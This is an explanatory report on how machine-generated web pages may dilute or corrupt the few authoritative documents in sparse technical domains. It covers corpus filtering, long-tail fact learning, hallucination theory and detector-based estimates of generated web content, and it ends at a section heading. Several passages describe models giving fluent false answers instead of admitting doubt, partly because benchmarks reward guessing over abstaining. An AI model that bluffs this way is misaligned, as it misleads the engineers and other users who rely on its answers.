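# Generated text in sparse technical domains and the reliability of future language models

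## The worry and the premises it rests on

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Language models now write a growing part of that web, and developers collect their output along with everything else. This may matter little for subjects on which people have written a great deal. But some technical subjects are covered by only a handful of manuals, standards and papers, so a modest number of machine-written pages could outnumber everything published by people with direct knowledge. The worry is that future models will learn the errors in those pages, or lose the rare facts that the pages leave out, even as the models improve at nearly everything else.

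### How web text reaches a model

A language model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It first learns to predict the next token from a large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Developers then train it further on smaller, more specific material, for instance to answer questions. The first stage needs so much text because most sequences of even three or four words are rare, and a small sample gives poor estimates of what follows them (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*).

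Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives the web roughly once a month. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) describes these archives as the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, including the web portions of the GPT and Llama models. Each archive is a non-random sample, because limits on the number of pages per site and a score for how well linked a site is affect what the crawler fetches. The paper's statistical model separates a persistent core of well-linked addresses from a shell of addresses that come and go. The paper does not examine technical niches, but a small manufacturer's support site probably belongs to the shell, and no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

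Companies with proprietary models usually publish little about their corpora beyond size, main sources and cutoff date, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so what they do with pages after the crawl is often secret. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. It documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives, ending in December 2024, that held 252.6 billion documents. They dropped pages from blocklisted sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then selected pages by topic and quality and added academic papers, code and other sources. The final corpus had 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied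 0.04%. None of the filters the developers list for web pages tests whether a language model wrote the page.

A sparse domain is a subject with few independent, authoritative documents in the text available for training. An authoritative document is one that somebody with direct knowledge of the subject wrote or checked, such as a manual, a standard, a peer-reviewed paper or a maintained reference. Independence matters because fifty copies of one manual contain no more information than one copy. A subject that has many standards can still be sparse if they are behind paywalls, which the Olmo crawler for academic papers, for example, did not bypass.

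Ten documents of average length would make up fewer than three tokens per billion of the Olmo corpus. Its developers say that a valuable but small source may have no impact at pretraining scale and is better suited to a later training stage.

A long-tail fact is one that appears in very few documents of a corpus. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) give rare diseases, local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and old craft techniques as specialised examples. They regard low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of difficulty, since some knowledge is also procedural or tacit and hardly exists as written statements.

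### Contamination and deliberate synthetic data

Generated text is text written wholly or mostly by a language model or a machine-translation system. Contamination occurs when such text enters a training corpus without anyone choosing, labelling or checking it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) treats contamination as a by-product of publishing model output that ends up in the training corpora of later models. The paper assumes no adversary, which distinguishes contamination from data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful text.

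Deliberate synthetic data is text that a developer generates and selects for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies one method, in which a model rephrases web pages into structured forms such as tutorials. (That paper uses "contamination" in a different sense, for the overlap between training text and benchmark questions.) Developers can inspect such data, discard the bad parts and measure how the rest affects a model. The worry concerns the generated pages that a crawler happens to pick up, which nobody checks in this way.

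*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) acknowledges that the border between human and generated text is blurring, because people increasingly write with models. A useful test of a technical document's reliability is whether a competent person checked it. A manual that an engineer drafted with a model is authoritative if the engineer then verified it line by line, but a fluent page that nobody verified isn't authoritative even if a person wrote it.

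### An invented pump

In an invented example, a small company makes a dosing pump whose relief valve should open at 4 bar. Ten authoritative documents give this value. Then 100 generated pages about the pump appear on the web. Of these, 40 give the correct value and 60 give 6 bar, the setting of a much more popular pump.

| | 4 bar (true) | 6 bar (false) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative documents | 10 | 0 | 10 |
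| Generated pages | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All | 50 | 60 | 110 |

Generated pages now make up 91% of the total. The false value appears in 60 statements and the correct one in 50, although every document from a knowledgeable source is correct.

A little algebra shows what the lead depends on. Let A be the number of authoritative documents, all correct, G the number of generated pages, and w the share of generated pages that give one particular wrong value, with the remainder correct. The false value leads when wG is greater than A + (1 − w)G, or

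(2w − 1)G > A.

With w at 0.6 and ten authoritative documents, the false value leads once there are more than 50 generated pages. With w at 0.55, it leads once there are more than 100. If w is 0.5 or lower, the false value never leads at any number of pages. For the false value to lead, the generated pages must therefore be numerous, wrong more often than right, and wrong in the same way. If the 60 erroneous pages had been spread evenly over ten different values, each value would have six statements supporting it, and 4 bar would still have 50. These counts describe only the corpus, and how a model trained on it would answer is a separate, empirical question.

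### Three ways to fail in a niche

When an engineer asks about the valve, a model that has learned nothing usable about it may say that it doesn't know. Badhe and colleagues attribute some of these responses to post-training, which can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions because it penalizes wrong answers. The engineer loses time when the model abstains, but then turns to the manual.

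A confident "6 bar" is worse because nothing in the answer prompts a check. Badhe and colleagues report that models asked about rare or weakly represented topics often produce fluent false statements when they should express doubt. This happens partly because pretraining rewards models for lowering their prediction error, which they do by favouring continuations that are common in general. For a rare fact, the common continuation is often false.

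A model can also mislead without stating anything false. Suppose the manual gives 4 bar for water and 3 bar for hot liquids, but the model's answers have narrowed to the most common case and include only the figure for water. An engineer with a hot liquid then gets the wrong setting from a true sentence. Researchers call a society-wide version of this narrowing "knowledge collapse". The evidence so far is partly reassuring. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 70 million claims from popular models of recent years and found that the variety of claims has generally increased over time, but variety could still shrink within a small subject.

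Contamination can change a model's failure from abstaining to answering wrongly. If ten documents were too few for the model to learn the setting, it might have abstained before the generated pages appeared and answered "6 bar" afterwards. With a different mix of pages, it might have begun to answer correctly, so more generated text about a niche is not always bad.

### The argument in six premises

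Broken into parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge of a niche depends on few documents.
2. Generated text can outnumber those documents.
3. The errors in generated text recur in the same form.
4. Training on the mixture teaches a model the errors or hides the facts.
5. Later models repeat the errors and make them worse.
6. Filters and records of origin do not remove the problem.

Conclusion: the reliability of language models in niches will fall while their average quality rises.

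Premises 1 to 4 are enough to harm a single generation of models. Premise 5 turns that harm into a progressive decline, and premise 6 makes it last. Public debate has concentrated on premise 5, known as model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. But someone who thinks model collapse is unlikely can still expect wrong pump settings if the first four premises hold.

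The claim that models depend on a few documents is most plausible for facts that somebody decided. A model that has learned hydraulics well might calculate the pressure drop in a pipe that no document describes, but it cannot calculate which setting a manufacturer chose or which form a county court requires. It can learn such facts only from the few documents that state them. Badhe and colleagues explain that models learn little from so few documents because the expected training signal from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs.

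Whether generated pages outnumber authoritative ones has to be determined separately for each niche. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that roughly 30% of the internet was generated content in 2025, but that is an average, and the share among pages about pumps could be almost anything. Jarvis and colleagues argue that small bodies of real text are easily overwhelmed. In their best case, generated text is distributed like other text, so every community ends up with a similar share. They find it plausible that the outcome will be worse, with generation becoming cheap for everyone while human writing still depends on resources, so that the generated share grows fastest where human text is scarce.

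Their subject is minority languages and marginalised communities, and the reasoning applies only partly to technical niches. A language has many speakers with reasons to publish, whereas pages about a pump with 300 owners would earn hardly any advertising income for someone who generates them for profit. But generating a page for every part number in a catalogue costs very little, whether or not anybody reads it.

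Jarvis and colleagues observe that the false statements of language models are not arbitrary and reflect biases in the models. They also discuss the opposite view, that there are many ways to be wrong and no single one should come to dominate. The algebra of the pump shows how much depends on whether the same errors recur. Models' tendency to produce common continuations suggests that different models, asked about an obscure pump, may well give the same number, taken from the same famous pump. Errors without such a shared source, such as a wrong serial number, are more likely to differ from model to model.

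Premise 4 most needs experiments, and contamination does not always do visible damage. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. Their test was small and did not target rare facts, so it is weak evidence about the pump, but it does count against the idea that any amount of generated text is harmful. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that adding generated text naively may cause collapse, whereas careful selection and training can reduce the risk or even improve a model.

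*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* offers a comparable reply to premise 5. It concludes, from theory and experiments, that repeated training survives contamination as long as each round includes real data. The difficulty for a sparse domain is that a corpus can include billions of real documents in every round and still contain none about this valve.

Myakala and colleagues object that many of the remedies require labels showing which texts a model wrote, which developers seldom have. *Learning from Synthetic Data* also assumes that such labels are missing. In its formal set-up, synthetic data is repeatedly added to a possibly small set of natural data, and nobody can be certain where any single example came from. Jarvis and colleagues fear that filters will delete authentic but unusual language. Removing duplicates works on wording rather than claims, so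 60 pages that repeated the same error in different words would all stay. The Olmo developers also keep the most recent document from each cluster of near-copies. If a model had rewritten the pump manual almost word for word and changed one figure, that rule could keep the altered copy and drop the original.

Still, premise 6 is weak for subjects with few documents. Although nobody can check the origin of 3.87 billion documents, someone who knows the pump well could list the ten good documents about it in an afternoon.

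The conclusion joins two trends that seem to conflict. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reconcile them by distinguishing population risk, a model's expected error over all real data, from tail risk, its expected error on rare data alone. Population risk can stay level while tail risk gets worse. In an invented example, one question in a thousand concerns a niche, and accuracy on those questions drops from 80% to 40% while accuracy on all others rises from 90% to 92%. Overall accuracy then rises from about 90% to just under 92%, so a developer who watches only the average sees progress.

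Schaeffer and colleagues, who are sceptical about model collapse, do not expect a catastrophic rise in population risk, because real data stays available alongside the generated text. They consider the popular picture of useless future models unrealistic. But they also forecast that some rare real data will be lost, and say it is unclear how much and how fast.

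## How models learn facts that appear in few documents

To test the first premise, that knowledge of a niche depends on few documents, some researchers count the documents in a real corpus that support a fact and check whether a model recalls it. Others invent facts and control how often they appear in the training data. Older results suggested that models could barely learn rare facts. Newer ones suggest that the largest models store many rare facts but often can't produce them, while small models can fail to learn a fact at all even after thousands of repetitions.

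### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran entity linking software, which recognises names in text and matches each one to a database entry, over several public training corpora. For the question "Where was Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. In a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

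Accuracy was still strongly related to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and above 55% when 10,000 were. To check whether rare questions were simply harder, the researchers also looked at human annotators who had the relevant text. The humans did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

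A retraining experiment tested whether relevant documents in the training data caused the higher accuracy. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of C4 in total) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because a model of this size couldn't answer most of them even with the documents.

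Performance on rare facts improved only slowly as models got larger. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) parameters to do well on them, and more than 10<sup>18</sup> for one set of questions. They didn't expect more web data to help much either. Mostly the same facts were rare in each corpus they examined, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so another crawl would mostly add documents on subjects that already had plenty. They thought it was more promising to let the model look up documents.

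### Stored but hard to recall

That extrapolation now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers where the model never stored the fact from those where it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, with ten questions per fact.

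In the storage test, a model receives the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it or answer a question about it. The researchers count the fact as stored if, in either format, more than half of the gradable answers from eight attempts are right. In the stricter recall test, the model gets no passage and must pass all four questions, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, if the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig there.

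GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were as follows.

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
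| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a direct success rate of about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from recall. In smaller models, storage is still the main obstacle. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

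The last row of the table concerns reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate text before it answers. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored. This is a little surprising, because recalling a simple fact, such as where a band first played, does not require several steps of logic. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two explanations. The first is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. When they replaced a model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that related facts help the model recall the right one. Most of the benefit remained when they switched reasoning off and gave the model a list of facts from its own reasoning,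 excluding any that revealed the answer.

The second mechanism carries a risk in niche domains. Gekhman and colleagues found that final answers were more often false when the reasoning contained invented facts. A model that tries to recall the dosing pump's setting by listing facts about similar pumps may therefore give the wrong number if some of those facts are invented.

These results may not apply well to a sparse domain. "Rare" here means that few people view the Wikipedia page, not that few documents state the fact. Developers deliberately include Wikipedia in their corpora and other sites copy it, so a "rare" fact may still appear in many documents. Calderon and colleagues describe their facts as relatively prominent and warn that the findings may not hold for other text. The storage test is also generous because it gives the model the text that precedes the fact. An engineer who has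 the first half of the relevant manual page probably has the second half too, and would not need the model to recall it.

### Rare facts outside Wikipedia

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied rarer facts by asking 38 models to name ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the works existed and matched the details given, and another model judged whether they were relevant. The researchers estimated how much text exists on each topic from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarship.

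For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters (in billions), S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation. The ratio of the first two coefficients is about 3.2, so a model with ten times as many parameters gains as much as it would from a literature about 1,600 times larger. Size can apparently make up for a great deal of missing text.

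Larger models have not fully made up for a scarcity of documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many, to reach 0.90 on the second topic.

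The 0.43 is one score on one topic, and across all 24 topics this model's scores had almost no correlation with the size of the literature. The task is also harder for topics with smaller literatures, because a model has to find ten good answers when very few exist. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, although the other four tested it against human ratings and found that it never passed a fabricated reference. The study is correlational, and only the developers know how often these works appear in the training data.

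In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the documents supporting each of 1,197 facts in the open training corpus of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. Across 12 languages, the logarithm of the count correlated at 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. For English, the cutoff that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts was 108 documents. This cutoff classified 82% of the English facts correctly, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well, and 108 should not be treated as a minimum.

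*LMEnt* (2025) traced a model with one billion parameters through its training. It reports that the model newly learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in a stretch of 20,000 training steps, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. A model may therefore learn a fact from ten documents, and a very large model is probably much more likely to, but it is not certain.

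### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. It extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Both results apply to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, and a manufacturer's choice of valve setting comes close.

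Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The argument has four steps.

1. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The denominator is the number of statements, and the number of different people plays no part.
2. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the items drawn so far have turned up only once, the chance that the next item is entirely new is also about 20%. So about one in five further birthday questions from the same source will concern somebody whose birthday the model has never met.
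3. For such a person the model can only guess, and a guess is right once in 365 times.
4. A base model, meaning one that has finished pretraining and had no further training, will usually guess. Pretraining pushes it to be calibrated, so that the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies in its training text. If that text nearly always gives a date, the model does too.

A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of these questions wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability of at least 99%,

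error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 364 wrong birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term is about 1.5 points for 100 million examples, but it reaches 20 points at about 300,000, which is enough to eliminate the guarantee in the example. The theorem can give a guarantee about all the settings in all the equipment manuals on the web taken together. Ten documents on one pump are too few for any guarantee, although the reasoning behind the theorem still makes sense there.

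The result uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, to estimate how much the data is missing. It does not imply that models forget those facts. To show that nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate in general, Kalai and Vempala constructed an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, sometimes invents a new one, and errs at close to the minimum rate. A model could reproduce a pump setting that one document states and still invent settings for pumps that no document describes.

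The minimum does not bind a finished product either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system can avoid these errors by answering what it knows and otherwise admitting ignorance, though it would then no longer be calibrated in their sense. They say this doesn't happen more often because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

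Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on samples of 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows a slope below one here because calibration worsened at the same time. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce false statements by up to 40%, which is in tension with the standard practice of removing duplicates.

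The original version of the theorem assumes that each document makes one statement, that no training statement is false, and that every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*). False statements in generated text violate the second assumption. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates above the minimum when the training text contains errors. Generated text also makes the singleton rate less informative. If a generated page copies a setting from the only manual that gives it, the setting no longer counts as a singleton, even though nobody has confirmed it.

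### A threshold below which models learn nothing

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments most directly relevant to dilution. The researchers invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Each time a person's biography appeared in the training data, its five sentences had a new order and newly chosen wording. The researchers mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from a given source. After training, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether its completion exactly matched the correct answer.

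Recall was negligible at low mixing ratios and rose sharply once the ratio passed a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies, did no better than random guessing at ratios up to 0.2. It reached 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and then jumped to about 80% at 0.4. Enlarging the model at a fixed ratio produced the same kind of jump.

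Recall stayed near zero below the threshold even when Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long. This run, at a ratio of 0.2, covered 512 billion tokens and included each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation treats training as a knapsack problem, in which the model's limited capacity goes to whatever lowers the average prediction error the most. Storing a fact lowers the error each time that fact comes up, so its value is proportional to its frequency. Learning the general patterns of web text also lowers the error, but with diminishing returns. While a model is small, learning another web pattern always lowers the error more than storing any biography, so the biographies get no capacity. Once the model is large enough, storing a biography lowers the error more. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same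 model size, which produces the jump.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that the error on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M<sup>−α</sup>, where C, A and α are constants. The gain from one more unit of capacity is then αA·M<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. A fact is worth storing when its frequency in the whole mixture exceeds a threshold proportional to that gain:

f<sub>threshold</sub> ∝ 1/M<sup>α+1</sup>.

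Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent α + 1 of 1.28 from the error on web text, and got 1.15 when they measured thresholds directly. Doubling a model's size therefore reduces how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4.

They also tested the pattern on real facts, using existing models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families and Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. Larger models again learned less popular facts, and the popularity a fact needed fell with model size roughly as a power law. The fit is loose. When the researchers used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

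A more recent experiment seems to contradict the threshold. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained a model with about 40 million parameters on a billion tokens, only 7.2% of them from biographies. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but recall rose steadily from 20% to 80% as the number of appearances increased from about 10 to 100. Why would 100 appearances be enough here when 3,000 were too few for Gu and colleagues?

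Frequency probably matters more than the total number of appearances. Lu and Zhang's facts became learnable at 10 to 100 appearances per billion tokens. In their long training run, Gu and colleagues spread 3,000 appearances over 512 billion tokens, or about six per billion. Their model began to learn at the ratio of 0.3, where the frequency is about nine per billion. In both experiments, models of this size began to learn facts at around ten appearances per billion tokens. The set-ups differ in other ways, so the close match may be partly luck. But Gu and colleagues also varied how much text the model processed at each step, and concluded that frequency per token governs how efficiently a model learns facts.

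### What dilution does to a niche

The dosing pump's valve setting appears far less often than these levels. If each of the pump's ten authoritative documents states the setting once, it appears fewer than two times per trillion tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. That is several thousand times too rare for a model with 70 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model needed two or three appearances per billion tokens. Extending the power law from there suggests that the setting becomes worth storing for models with between 100 and 300 billion parameters.

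This estimate extrapolates the law over a several-hundredfold increase in model size, so it could be badly wrong. It also assumes that training continues until the model has learned everything worth learning. In a single pass over the corpus, the setting would appear ten times, which is roughly when learning started in Lu and Zhang's experiment. Still, the estimate is consistent with the other evidence that small models cannot learn such a fact and that very large ones might.

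The threshold depends on how often a fact appears in the whole corpus, so the 100 generated pages about the pump hardly affect it. They make up 91% of the text about the pump but a tiny share of the corpus. Growth in text about everything else would make the setting less frequent. If generated text doubled the size of the corpus and still only ten documents gave the setting, it would be half as frequent, and a model would need to be 1.7 to 1.8 times as large to learn it.

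The harm also depends on what the added text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on mixtures in which seven-eighths of the data was junk that resembled random facts. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the amount of useful knowledge per parameter fell by a factor of 20 compared with training without junk. With 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), by contrast, larger models trained for long enough performed surprisingly well despite added random text, and shuffled words even improved their performance.

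These results conflict less than they appear to. Random characters and shuffled words contain no facts to store, but generated web pages contain many specific claims, so they are probably more like Allen-Zhu and Li's junk. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also measures average prediction error, which can hide poorer learning of rare facts. When Lu and Zhang trained their model with less precise arithmetic, its average error on web text rose by only about 2%, but a fact had to appear 1.5 times as often for the model to learn it.

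Of the 100 generated pages about the pump, the 40 correct ones could bring the true setting above the threshold for a model that would otherwise have missed it, and the 60 wrong ones could do the same for the wrong setting. The experiments by Gu and colleagues can't show which setting a model would learn, because each invented person had only one set of facts and their theory assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information.

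Other features of those experiments limit how well they apply to a real niche. Gu and colleagues trained their largest models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on only two billion and one billion tokens respectively, and with much smaller sets of biographies. The biographies were uniform, whereas a real subject mixes easy and hard facts that appear with different frequencies. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in such a mixture, though they think each fact still has its own threshold. An invented person's birthplace also has no connection to anything else a model has learned, so below the threshold the models did no better than chance. A model asked about an obscure pump, however, can answer with the setting of a famous one.

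## Where generated text is common and where it is the majority

The second premise is that generated text can outnumber the authoritative documents on a subject. For the dosing pump, a large generated share is not enough to put the false value ahead. If g is the generated share of all pages about the pump, and w is again the share of generated pages that give one particular wrong value, the earlier inequality becomes

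g > 1/(2w).

If 60% of generated pages give the same false value (w = 0.6), that value leads only when more than 83% of pages are generated. Even if every generated page gave it, more than half of all pages would have to be generated for it to lead. Generated pages are not a majority in surveys of the whole web. The most thorough survey estimates that about a quarter of crawlable pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. The best-documented majorities are in small-language editions of Wikipedia. Nobody seems to have counted generated pages by technical subject.

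### A quarter of crawlable pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives dated from January 2019 to August 2026. For each archive, they drew about 20,000 domains (registered site addresses, such as example.com) and then picked pages at random within each domain. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, which excludes menus, login pages and most single posts. About 58% of pages in the archives meet this condition.

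In August 2026, about 24% of such pages contained generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so the share written wholly or mostly by a model must be lower. For example, a pump manual counts towards the 24% if an engineer used a chatbot to tidy its grammar.

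The average hides large differences between kinds of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
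| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The first two rows rank domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how well linked those domains are. The highest-ranked group has about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The lowest-ranked group contains 90% of all domains. Visokay and colleagues' examples from the two lowest groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a Louisville dog-walking service.

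Central and peripheral domains also differ in language, domain type and page length, but these differences don't explain the gap. When the researchers gave every group the same mix of these features, the shares still ranged from 11.1% to 26.7%. They calculated that the two lowest groups account for 79% of the increase since December 2021, largely because those groups hold about 70% of the pages. The share also rose more in those groups, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere.

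If a university or a regulator publishes a sparse domain's authoritative documents, they are in a part of the web where generated text is still uncommon. The website of a small pump manufacturer probably belongs to the least-linked group, where generated text is most common. Many of the generated pages in that group are probably marketing copy for the business that owns the site, and they aren't necessarily about pumps or in conflict with the manual. The survey covers only pages that the crawler retrieved as text, so manuals published as PDFs are probably missing, as is anything behind a login.

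### How to correct a raw count

Nobody can observe directly who wrote 5.1 million pages, so all of these surveys rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. A detector misses some generated pages and wrongly flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the share of generated texts that it flags. Its specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The pages that it flags are a mixture:

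flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of generated pages from the share a detector flags, given the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10% of pages. The true share is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.79, or 11.4%. Among 1,000 pages, about 114 would be generated. The detector would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 886, for a total of 100 flagged pages.

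The correction can also lower the estimate. If the same detector flags 1% of the pages on a subject, the corrected share is zero, because false positives alone would produce that many flags.

The denominator measures how much better the detector is than guessing. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags human and generated pages equally often. A small denominator magnifies any error in the flagged share. With a denominator of 0.37, overstating the flagged share by one percentage point raises the estimate by 2.7 points.

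Visokay and colleagues built this correction into a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true shares together, so that uncertainty about the detectors widens the intervals. To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on the 30 archives from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. Open Pangram, their main detector, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, although they had set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of the bilingual pages, which is more than the final estimate of the generated share of such pages.

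A check with a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, indicated that these flags were errors and not early machine text. Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 old pages it examined, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

The false positives clustered on particular domains, which suggests that site templates triggered the detector. Specification sheets and parts catalogues follow templates too, so raw counts could be especially misleading for technical pages.

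Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires texts known to come from a model. On English benchmarks, Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the texts with AI involvement, depending on the collection. It detected only 36% of the non-English test texts, which came from models of around 2023 and covered a handful of languages. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that appear in none of the test collections. The 17.0% figure for these non-English pages as a whole is therefore much less certain than the English figure, and it can't be used as an estimate for any single language. Its interval, 15.4% to 18.4%, is probably too narrow.

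The survey's second detector, Binoculars, contributed little, so the headline estimate depends mostly on the other one. In the fitted model, Binoculars' sensitivity plus specificity minus one averaged between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the kind of page, so it did hardly better than guessing on real web pages. Some of the survey's simplifications lower the estimate. The researchers counted any machine text from before 2022 as a false positive, and they assumed that the two detectors miss pages independently, when they tend to miss the same ones.

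### Why other surveys report 10%, 35% or 50%

Three other recent surveys produced very different numbers.

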